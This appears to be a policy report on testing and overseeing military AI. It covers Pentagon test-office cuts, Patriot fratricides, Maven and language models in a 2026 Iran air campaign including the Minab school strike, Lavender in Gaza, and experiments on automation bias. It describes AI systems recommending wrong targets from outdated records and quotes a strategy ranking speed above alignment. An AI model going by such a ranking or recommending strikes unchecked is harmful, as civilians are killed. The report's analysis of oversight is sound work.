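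The department also doesn't know exactly how many AI specialists it employs. In an earlier review, GAO asked for a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The department planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish, and Bot Mutiny reports that GAO's earlier workforce recommendations were still open in May. Until that work is done, officials can only guess how many people could test a learned model, or how many more they would have to hire.

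### The case for cuts and waivers

Hegseth's May 2025 order was based on an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the test office. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. Some duplication is deliberate, because the office reviews the plans and results of service test agencies that are already independent of the programme offices. If an agency has done its job well, the second review may add weeks without changing the conclusion.

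A better argument for fielding a new system untested is that troops who wait for it have to use the old one, which has faults too. Suppose the Navy's current method finds 70 of every 100 mines. A new detector has a 90 per cent chance of being a good one that finds 90, and a 10 per cent chance of being a bad one that finds only 40. If the Navy fields it untested, it would find 85 of every 100 mines on average, which is better than the current method despite the risk of fielding a bad detector.

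Now suppose a test could show for certain whether the detector is good. The Navy would use the detector if it passed and keep the old method if it failed, so it could expect to find 88 mines per 100 after the test. During the test, crews would still find only 70. Compared with using the detector untested, the Navy would expect to find 15 fewer mines per 100 during the test and three more afterwards. If mines arrive at a steady rate, testing increases the total found only if it takes less than a sixth of the time until the next version replaces the detector. The test could last up to four months for a detector that is replaced after two years, but only about two weeks for one that is replaced after three months.

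This is a strong argument against putting a monthly update through a test designed for a ship, but it does not justify fielding everything untested. If a bad system could strike civilians or its own side, the harm could be far greater than a few missed mines, and a longer test would be worthwhile. The calculation also uses invented numbers and assumes that the Navy already knows the chance of getting a bad detector, which would be a guess without past test results.

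Supporters of speed can also argue that developers learn things from field use that they cannot learn on a test range. Under the strategy, units would try AI systems continuously, report problems within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. This makes sense for learned models, because no test set covers every seabed or every kind of camouflage. A force that keeps a detector on the range for a year may learn less than one that uses it in the field every week and records its misses as well as its successes.

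The strategy calls military AI a race and asserts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its users want. The strategy doesn't estimate either risk. The comparison also depends on how well rivals test their own systems, and China publishes nothing like GAO's audits. Chinese military journals discuss the difficulty of obtaining combat data and of testing AI, but they can't show how long Chinese tests take or how often systems fail them. China might be fielding AI faster than the United States or struggling with the same problems.

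### The loss of an independent judge

Critics reply that the test office exists to report bad news that others have reasons to avoid reporting. Even a service test agency answers to the head of the service that wants the weapon, whereas the Pentagon's test office can take its findings to Congress. A second review can look redundant when the first was honest, but lawmakers gave the office responsibility for live-fire testing in 1986 after Army officials had allegedly misled them about the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier.

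Responsibility for AI has also become more concentrated. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) recounts that the department moved the Chief Digital and AI Office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to "drive AI adoption". The under secretary already oversaw developmental testing and, under the January strategy, also sets up the board that can waive test requirements. One official is therefore responsible for speeding up adoption, overseeing much of the testing and deciding when to skip some of it. The operational test office is outside this chain of command, so the case for keeping it strong has grown since the cuts.

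Little public evidence supports the claim that the cuts removed only waste. In August 2026, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth that the department had provided no analysis to justify the reorganisation (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Both are Democrats who oppose the cuts, but the department could answer them by publishing its internal review. The number of authorised posts also rose from 30 to 45 within seven months, which suggests that the first cut went too deep. The projected saving of $300 million is about 0.02 per cent of the $1.5 trillion that the department has proposed to spend in 2027, and repairing one faulty weapon could easily cost more than the cuts would save.

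The cuts may not make testing faster. A waiver saves time by removing a step, whereas cutting staff keeps the step and leaves fewer people to read the same test plan, some of them now working outside their field. In the example of the eight-month test, planning and reporting took seven months. A larger office with standing plans for routine updates, its own data repository and advance access to vendors' models could probably shorten both, and it could still tell Congress when a system had failed.

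In its June 2026 review, GAO left Congress several choices, including whether to require the office to oversee middle-tier and classified programmes in some form, which no explicit rule now guarantees. Congress could also reconsider whether the office's director has enough authority over staffing to provide the oversight it expects. That month, the office was still analysing how many people it needed, a year after the department had cut its staff.

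## What can combat use show that testing cannot?

In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. Later in the campaign, another Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Patriot is a ground-based air defence system that the US Army has used since the 1980s. Its computer classified objects in the sky by rules engineers had written, so it did not use AI in the present sense. But like officers using AI systems today, its crews had little time to decide whether to trust a machine that was usually right.

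### What tests of Patriot had already found

The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the classification rules covered such missiles worldwide, not just Iraq's, and were broad enough to fit an aircraft coming in to land. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio query, but the Tornado's did not answer, most likely because its power had failed without warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew knew little about other aircraft in the area. If the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

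Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before a missile was fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by the psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootdowns, describes how this precaution contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile there, the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

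The crews had reacted quickly, engaged early and trusted the system, as the Army had taught them. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that blamed 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles. During that time, officers had lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the sky.

Tests had missed little about the machine itself. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified objects, but engineers never fully fixed the fault and the crews' training did not warn of it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reported that the radio identification system had also performed poorly in many exercises. The Army had assumed that crews would catch the computer's mistakes, but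 testers had never checked this. They treated crew performance as a secondary matter that questionnaires could mostly cover.

The war did show how often the fault would matter. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. At that rate, testers flying friendly aircraft past the batteries at random would have needed roughly 61,000 sorties for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one shootdown. They could find the misclassification in far fewer trials by staging difficult cases, but such trials cannot show how common those cases are in a war.

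Patriot's accuracy also depended on the mix of missiles and aircraft it encountered. American Patriot units engaged nine real ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 82 per cent of their engagements were correct. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and everything else had stayed the same, the figure would have been 99.8 per cent. The Army had prepared Patriot for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were many friendly aircraft in the sky.

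The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success and recommended giving operators more control. Hawley's team also wanted more expert crews. Three deaths had made the system's faults impossible to deny, but they were not fully fixed. The Army changed some of its training and procedures, but a later test of software meant to correct the faults again produced frequent mock shootdowns of friendly aircraft. The request to release that software mostly left out the crews' problems. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

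### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. Its planners relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon image recognition project. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Vision models mark possible targets in drone and satellite images, and a user can compare the available weapons and order a strike from the same screen. The language model Claude lets analysts ask questions in ordinary language and can look for patterns across thousands of detections.

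American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. It is less clear how many targets the AI proposed. The Washington Post (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Maven and Claude had suggested hundreds of targets during planning, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Central Command generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets with Claude. The number struck may differ from the number a model proposed, because intelligence agencies had presumably listed many of these sites long before the war.

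By the end of 38 days, the total had reached 13,000. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave Congress many figures about the campaign, and his department gave others to the press. Most of them measure output, speed or use:

| Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours | Output |
| About 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | Output |
| Coordination of targeting cut from weeks to hours | Speed |
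| More than 50,000 people with access to Maven | Use |
| About 20 billion tokens (pieces of text) processed on a peak day | Use |
| 60% of objects correctly identified, against 84% for human analysts | Accuracy, in 2024 |
| Below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility | Accuracy, in 2024 |

The accuracy figures come from evaluations done about two years before the war, and accuracy may have been much higher or lower by the time it began. They also measure how well objects were recognized in images, not how well targets were chosen, so multiplying 13,000 by 40 per cent would not give the number of mistaken strikes.

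Kane and Chaudhry assert that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications were correct during the campaign. A classified count could exist without their knowledge. But Stanley (2026) had an obvious opportunity to mention one in *Written Statement for the Record*, where he told Congress that the question was no longer "whether it works" but how to extend it to three million users. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports him stressing that his office tests its algorithms diligently, and arguing that people and machines make fewer mistakes together than either does alone. He may be right, but the number of targets struck is not evidence that he is, because a system that quickly proposed the wrong buildings would also raise that number.

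### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. According to The New York Times (2026), a preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible. The building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and officers at Central Command had created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to Just Security, the school was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images after that showed a fence, bright paint and playgrounds.

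Early accounts played down AI's role. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), sources blamed people for the strike. But *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a later Bloomberg investigation in which people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard site, and that Maven had included it among the sites it recommended for attack. They also said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the strike, and the published accounts do not appear to show whether Claude had any part in the recommendation.

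These accounts are compatible. People let the record go out of date, Maven passed the error on as a recommendation, and other people approved it. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people who needed it, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Part of the targeting software may have worked, since The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the software contained repeated warnings to check old intelligence, which officials ignored to save time.

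Nearly all of this comes from unnamed sources. An official told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that Central Command received the findings of an independent military investigation in April. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November elections. As of late October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

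An ordinary accuracy test could easily have missed this error. If testers had compared Maven's recommendations with the military's own list of known sites, they would have marked the school as a correct recommendation, because the list classified it as a military facility. To find the mistake, they would have had to check the list against recent images.

### Front-line updates in Ukraine

Ukrainian drone makers revise their software based on reports from crews at the front. Stanley held up this approach as a model for the Pentagon, praising the ability to identify problems on the battlefield and field solutions "at the speed of warfare". The crews' complaints show where the software falls short against real jamming and camouflage, which no test range could reproduce.

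Measured hit rates are much harder to find than praise for the method. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer quoted by Air Force Times, said that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because of camouflage. This is one developer's estimate, without the number of attempts, the conditions or the software version. It seems to describe how many targets the software finds, not how many the drones hit. Still, a developer has little reason to understate what the technology can do.

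Even a careful count can mislead when some outcomes go unrecorded. Suppose crews launch 100 drones, video of the final approach survives for 70 of them, and 42 of those hit. The recorded hit rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could be between 42 and 72 per cent, depending on what happened to the other 30. Jamming can both cut the video and make a drone miss, so the true rate is probably near the bottom of that range.

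Comparing software versions is also difficult. Suppose 40 of 100 drones hit their targets with the old software and 55 of 100 do with an update. Luck alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in thirty, but crews may have saved the update for clear days, or the enemy may have moved its jammers. If the maker releases another update the following week, the count has to start again. This may not matter much to the maker, which needs to know what to fix next and can learn that from one video of a drone attacking a decoy. But a commander deciding how far to rely on the drone needs a hit rate, which frequent updates make harder to measure.

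### Reported error rates in Gaza

The best-known error rate for an AI system in combat comes from Gaza. According to an investigation by +972 Magazine, which Kane and Chaudhry summarise, an Israeli system called Lavender flagged some 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers estimated that 10 per cent of these identifications were wrong, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. If the estimate held for the whole list, the system wrongly identified about 3,700 people.

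The Israeli military disputes parts of this account. In 2024 it denied using AI to identify people as militants, described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Responsible Statecraft nevertheless treats the 10 per cent figure as an established rate that Israeli forces largely ignored. That is too confident, because the figure comes from unnamed officers and the military has not confirmed it.

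Even if the figure is accurate, it is limited because it depends on who counted as a militant and what the officers checked the names against. If they used the same intelligence that had gone into the system, they would have missed any errors in that intelligence, as with the list that included the school in Minab. At 20 seconds each, one person working 40 hours a week could review all 37,000 names in about five weeks. Such short reviews are unlikely to remove many errors, so the error rate after human approval might be little better than the system's own. Even so, an internal estimate of 10 per cent is more information than the Pentagon has published about Maven's accuracy in Iran.

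### Why combat is a poor experiment

After a strike, it may be impossible to establish what was there, because analysts see a ruined building from above and anyone who knows who was inside is dead or on the other side. Even in air defence, where radar tracks every engagement, the results can be in doubt for years. Theodore Postol, a physicist quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, co-wrote an influential critique of Patriot's performance in the 1991 Gulf War. Of the nine missile engagements in Iraq in 2003, the Defense Science Board later declared eight successful, because enough other sensors had observed them, and judged the ninth only a probable success.

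AI can make this worse if it also checks its own results. The Washington Post reported that after strikes in Iran began, AI tools helped evaluate them. If the evaluation draws on the same records as the recommendation, a hit on the school counts as the destruction of a military building. Commanders also tend to learn about the targets they attack, but seldom find out whether a proposal they rejected was right or what the system overlooked. Combat records therefore show more of a system's false alarms than its misses.

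Wars also lack a comparison group. CSIS describes the first day in Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI, because the weapons, the enemy and the years of preparation differed too. To measure what Maven added, planners would have to prepare some targets with it and similar ones without it, then compare the results, which few commanders would accept in the middle of a campaign.

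Public evidence about combat use depends on who has a reason to disclose it. The Pentagon published figures on Maven's output but declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of results. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* reports that the model Grok's link to strikes on Iran became public through sworn testimony from Stanley, which the government had filed to defend a data centre's gas turbines against an environmental lawsuit. Critics also choose which cases to highlight. Minab, the worst known case, was one target among 13,000 and can't show how common such cases are. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* notes that the White House called all the targets legitimate while news media reported the destruction of civilian facilities, and nobody has published the list of targets that would settle the matter.

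Any measured rate also goes out of date as the enemy adapts. If Russian troops improve their camouflage, a detector's results from March may be useless by June, even though its software hasn't changed. Location matters as much as time. Success against fixed sites in Iran is weak evidence about mobile launchers in another country, particularly one with better air defences and decoys.

The most serious objection is ethical. Patients in a drug trial agree to take part, and doctors can stop the trial if the drug does harm, but the children in Minab had not agreed to anything. An armed force therefore cannot justify a strike by what it might learn, and it should not use people as test subjects to find out whether a model works. If it is going to fight with the system anyway, though, failing to record the results protects nobody and leaves other civilians exposed to the same error.

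### What a range cannot reproduce

Combat combines faults that testers usually examine separately. Separate tests of the Tornado's radio equipment, Patriot's classification rules and the crew's training would each have found one weakness. The aircraft was lost because all three weaknesses were present at once, along with missing codes and a missing communications set. Users also change their procedures under pressure. Commanders introduced the standby order after the Tornado was lost, so no earlier test could have included it.

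Real opponents attack parts of a system that a test plan may leave out. Early in Epic Fury, Iranian drones and missiles struck at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Stanley. A test of Maven that assumed its computing power would stay available would not have covered such attacks. Demand can also strain a system. Peak daily use of the language model rose more than fortyfold during the campaign, and Stanley told a conference that his biggest fear was no longer the enemy but whether the department could keep up. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) adds that the war revealed the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture.

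Real data also go out of date in ways that test data don't. The record of the school had been wrong for about ten years, but the error killed people only during a real campaign, with thousands of targets and little time. A test lasting a few weeks, using files prepared by its organisers, would probably not have contained such a record. The *2024 Annual Report* of DOT&E, the Pentagon's own testing office, acknowledges that the complexity of AI "cannot be adequately tested in dedicated operational tests alone", and calls for data from the whole life of a system.

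Evidence from combat is better for refuting claims than for supporting them. One confirmed strike based on an outdated record would disprove the claim that officers will catch such records before a strike. A thousand strikes without a known mistake are much weaker evidence for the claim, since it may be that nobody looked for mistakes.

### What a combat record has to contain

Combat use becomes evidence only if somebody can reconstruct what the system did and compare it with what was there. Investigators often cannot do this. The Defense Science Board found often too little data to establish exactly why the Patriot incidents had happened. Official accounts also disagree about how long the crew had to decide about the Tornado. The British summary gives about one minute, and Hawley gives less than ten seconds. The difference matters because a crew might have time to question the computer in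 a minute but almost certainly not in ten seconds.

The cases above suggest what a useful log would contain:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Version of the model and its settings | Results from different versions are not results for one system |
| Sources behind each proposal, and their age | The record of the school was about a decade out of date |
| Every proposal, including those that people rejected | A list of strikes alone hides the system's other errors |
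| What the operator saw, including warnings, and for how long | It shows whether human review could have worked |
| Weather, jamming, camouflage and decoys | Maven's accuracy halved in poor conditions |
| The outcome, who judged it and from what evidence | The system should not be the only judge of its own proposals |

The log has to cover every use, because calculating an error rate requires the total number of uses as well as the number of errors. Logging also has to start before the fighting, because staff who reconstruct their reasons after a disaster will remember them selectively, and a system that never stored the rejected proposals can't recover them later. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would cover part of the list, but its central record of failures and near misses would lack the total number of uses.

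Reviewers could estimate the error rate without investigating all 13,000 targets. They could draw 300 at random and check each against sources that Maven had not used, such as new images, intercepted messages or reports from the ground. If 30 proved to be mistakes, the error rate for the whole campaign would probably lie between 7 and 14 per cent. The selection has to be random, because a sample drawn from complaints would overstate the error rate and the commander's favourite examples would understate it. Some cases would remain unclear, and reviewers should report how many instead of counting them as successes. They would also need a separate sample of rejected proposals to learn whether officers had been removing the system's mistakes or its good suggestions.

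Such a review could stay secret and still help commanders and the operational test office, although the public would have to take its conclusions on trust. It would require little work compared with the campaign. If each case took one analyst a day, ten analysts would finish the 300 in six weeks, soon enough to affect decisions about a model that stays in service for three months.

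## When do service members rely on AI too much or too little?

A random review of strikes could show how many wrong targets officers had approved, but not whether they rely on the system sensibly, because an officer could keep that number at zero by rejecting every proposal. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance on AI, distinguishes over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Calibrated reliance avoids both mistakes.

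Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to over-reliance. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even when the evidence favours it. Reliance is what people do with advice, so it can differ from the trust they report in a survey. An officer who distrusts a program may still follow it because there is no time to do anything else.

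### How much a person adds

Suppose a program labels vehicles as military or civilian and is right in a share *a* of cases. An officer accepts or rejects each label. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong label produces the right one, so:

Team accuracy = a × P(accept when the AI is right) + (1 − a) × P(reject when the AI is wrong)

If the program is right 90 per cent of the time, three different officers would get these results:

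| Officer | Accepts correct labels | Rejects wrong labels | Accepts overall | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 95% | 30% | 92.5% | 88.5% |
| Alert | 95% | 70% | 88.5% | 92.5% |
| Sceptical | 75% | 80% | 69.5% | 75.5% |

The trusting officer makes the program's results less accurate. Rejecting 5 per cent of the correct labels lowers accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, and catching 30 per cent of the wrong ones recovers only 3. To offset the loss, this officer would have to catch 45 per cent of the wrong labels. The sceptical officer catches the most mistakes but does far more damage by overturning a quarter of the correct labels. The trusting officer has a higher approval rate than the alert one but a worse result.

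The more accurate a program is, the harder it is for an officer to improve on it. If the program is 99 per cent accurate, an officer who rejects 5 per cent of the correct labels lowers accuracy by almost 5 percentage points, and catching every mistake would raise it by only 1. An officer who catches 70 per cent of the mistakes would have to reject fewer than one in 140 correct labels to improve accuracy at all.

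The formula counts all mistakes equally, but some do more harm than others. An officer who wrongly overturns a "civilian" label may kill civilians, which is worse than wrongly overturning a "military" label and perhaps sparing a tank. Testers should therefore report the rates for each kind of label separately.

### What officers say about trust

Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 for *AI, trust, and the war room*. Each officer read nine randomly generated descriptions of an AI system in a large war and rated each from strong distrust to strong trust. Lushenko converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

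The highest level of precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, or a little less than half a step on the original five-point scale. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with a system over which people kept some control, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with no regulation. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust by 0.31 at their highest level. Whether China or Russia also used the technology made no clear difference.

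The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports usable answers from nearly a hundred officers, a convenience sample that did not represent the US military. Their preferences are sensible and count against the idea that senior officers trust AI blindly. But the survey's descriptions told them how precise the system was and how many civilians it had killed. An officer reviewing a proposed target usually knows neither, and nobody in the survey had to accept or reject advice.

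### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

Experiments can measure reliance directly by asking people a question, giving them advice and recording whether they change their answer. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used this method with 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails, then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

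Participants who knew least about AI changed their answers after seeing its advice an estimated 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. The differences are modest, and switching was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background whose highest score was 0.86, so the drop among those with the most background is based on relatively few people.

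In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier participants who were of similar age and had attended university. The analysis used the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched their answers to match it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

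This is encouraging, but the groups differed in more than military training. The civilians took part in 2022, three years before the cadets. They also got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, while the cadets got 77 per cent, so the civilians had more reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but they acknowledge they cannot prove that training caused it.

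They also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 per cent of trials for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the civilians. The advice was right in about half of the trials, so these figures imply that people kept their first answer almost nine times out of ten when the AI was right. Many presumably did so because that answer was already correct, not because they were averse to AI advice. The number of trials supports this reading. The design would give the cadets about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516, so it can't be limited to rounds in which the cadet and the AI disagreed. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about over-reliance than about under-reliance.

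The study also shows why surveys of trust are a poor substitute for observing behaviour. Cadets scored 0.61 on an index of trust in AI and civilians scored 0.59, but the civilians followed wrong advice about twice as often. In the combined sample, neither trust nor AI background predicted who would follow wrong advice.

### Deciding whether to shoot

People deferred to AI much more in a simulated drone war. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians, for 0.65 seconds each. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they then chose whether to fire a missile.

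When the robot disagreed with their identification, 135 participants at a university reversed it 58 per cent of the time, and 423 people online reversed it 67 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent at the university and from 65 to 41 per cent online. The robot had told participants it could be wrong, and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

The participants were civilians, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real targeting. But the contrast with the cadets suggests that people rely on AI more when they cannot check it. The cadets could compare the aircraft's wings with a guide, but the drone participants could no longer see the mark on the image. When the robot disagreed, participants who kept their answer had been 66 per cent confident on average, and those who changed it had been 49 per cent confident. Taking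 advice when unsure is reasonable if the adviser is competent, but the participants who changed their answer were wrong to assume the robot was competent without any evidence.

Two experiments with military participants found little or no automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), whose abstract Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference.

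That is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers always prefer a machine's recommendation. But officers can trust AI less than they trust a human analyst and still trust both too much, so the comparison does not show how many wrong recommendations the participants would have caught. They were also answering researchers' questions, not working through a long list of targets during a war. Early reports from Gaza described reviews of about 20 seconds, but Kahn and colleagues consider those reports likely incorrect.

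*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment with 81 trainee officers in Australia. Each trainee acted as the gunner of a remote weapon, watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared in each. Some clips had AI labels on the objects in view, and some of these labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to the decisions. The trainees seem to have relied on their own judgment of what they saw, so they were neither misled by wrong labels nor helped by correct ones. With 972 decisions in total, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

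Evidence about language models is thinner. Military Strategy Magazine describes an experiment at the US Army War College, with staff officers from US Army Northern Command, in which the models could not calculate reliably, reason properly about geography or remember enough over long tasks. Students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College have also used a language model in several planning exercises, according to War on the Rocks. Such exercises can show what a model does badly, but no public experiment seems to measure how often serving officers accept its wrong advice. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* warns that language models can make users more likely to accept mistakes by presenting them confidently and inventing justifications.

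### What changes reliance

Harder conditions increase reliance on AI at least somewhat. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the difficult rounds. Those rounds combined hidden features with time pressure and always came last, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown. Less skilled participants also relied on AI more. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

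People also respond to claims about testing. Horowitz and Kahn told some participants that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and others that this was still in progress. The cadets in the later experiment switched 8.5 per cent of the time for the well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent for the other, while comparable civilians hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration, and in service it would be sensible to trust a tested system more. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. If a programme office calls a system "tested" after its developers have replaced the model, the label could mislead the officers who pay most attention to testing.

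Displayed confidence can be just as hard to interpret. Small Wars Journal's *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence at the Strategic Frontier* (2026) considers a system that reports being "90% confident". An airport security officer might find this too low to let a bag through, while a clinician might find it implausibly high for a diagnosis. People can also be swayed just by hearing that an AI made a choice. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, no participant who judged alone picked a certain person as the terrorist, but 35 per cent did after hearing that an AI had chosen him.

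Explanations of AI recommendations have had mixed results. They reduced aversion in the Israeli experiments and, according to the abstract, encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But Small Wars Journal cites substantial evidence that transparent design can raise trust without improving decisions. Kahn and colleagues add that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely. A tester would want to know whether explanations help officers tell good recommendations from bad ones, because making both more convincing would worsen over-reliance.

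The errors people see can lead them to rely on AI too much or too little. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Yet Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which one failure increased distrust of AI that was normally very reliable. A crew may stop checking a system after a first month without errors, or switch it off after an error on the first day. How a system reacts to its own error may also affect trust. Holbrook and colleagues describe earlier research in which people found a robot that reacted emotionally to its own obvious mistake more trustworthy than a neutral robot that made no mistakes.

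These findings make a good case for training crews on a system's known failures, which the Army failed to do with Patriot before 2003. There is little direct evidence of how well such training works in a military setting. The cadets' results are consistent with a benefit from training, but Kahn and colleagues did not test this by training some cadets and not others. General lessons about AI may not be enough, since AI background did not predict the cadets' mistakes. Practice at spotting a particular system's errors seems more promising.

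Designers can also make people think before they see the advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which such measures reduced over-reliance. The participants were planning healthy meals, so the effect may differ in a headquarters under fire.

### Does a human in the loop make AI safe?

A human in the loop is a person who must approve each decision before the system acts. Many policies treat this person as the main safeguard. An alert officer can notice a playground in a satellite image or remember that a unit has moved, and the one in the example above prevents most of the program's mistakes. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how AI could, ideally, handle technical detail and leave people more time for larger questions, such as compliance with the laws of war.

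People can also override a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Small Wars Journal cites the same disaster as an example of trusting a system too much, which shows how hard it is to draw lessons about reliance from a single case.

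Michael Santoro, a professor of management writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that last-minute human approval is least reliable in the situations where people most want it. In his example, soldiers who have been warned about a white van see one and must judge whether it is a threat from its movements, timing and surroundings. Santoro argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, developers can build them into a model, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. He wants commanders to decide in advance how to balance missed threats against civilian deaths, and operators to watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong instead of second-guessing each target.

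Others share his concern about speed. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that the opportunity for real deliberation shrinks when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* raises the same problem for fighter pilots who supervise drones, and notes that the controllers of some AI-enabled weapons already feel outpaced.

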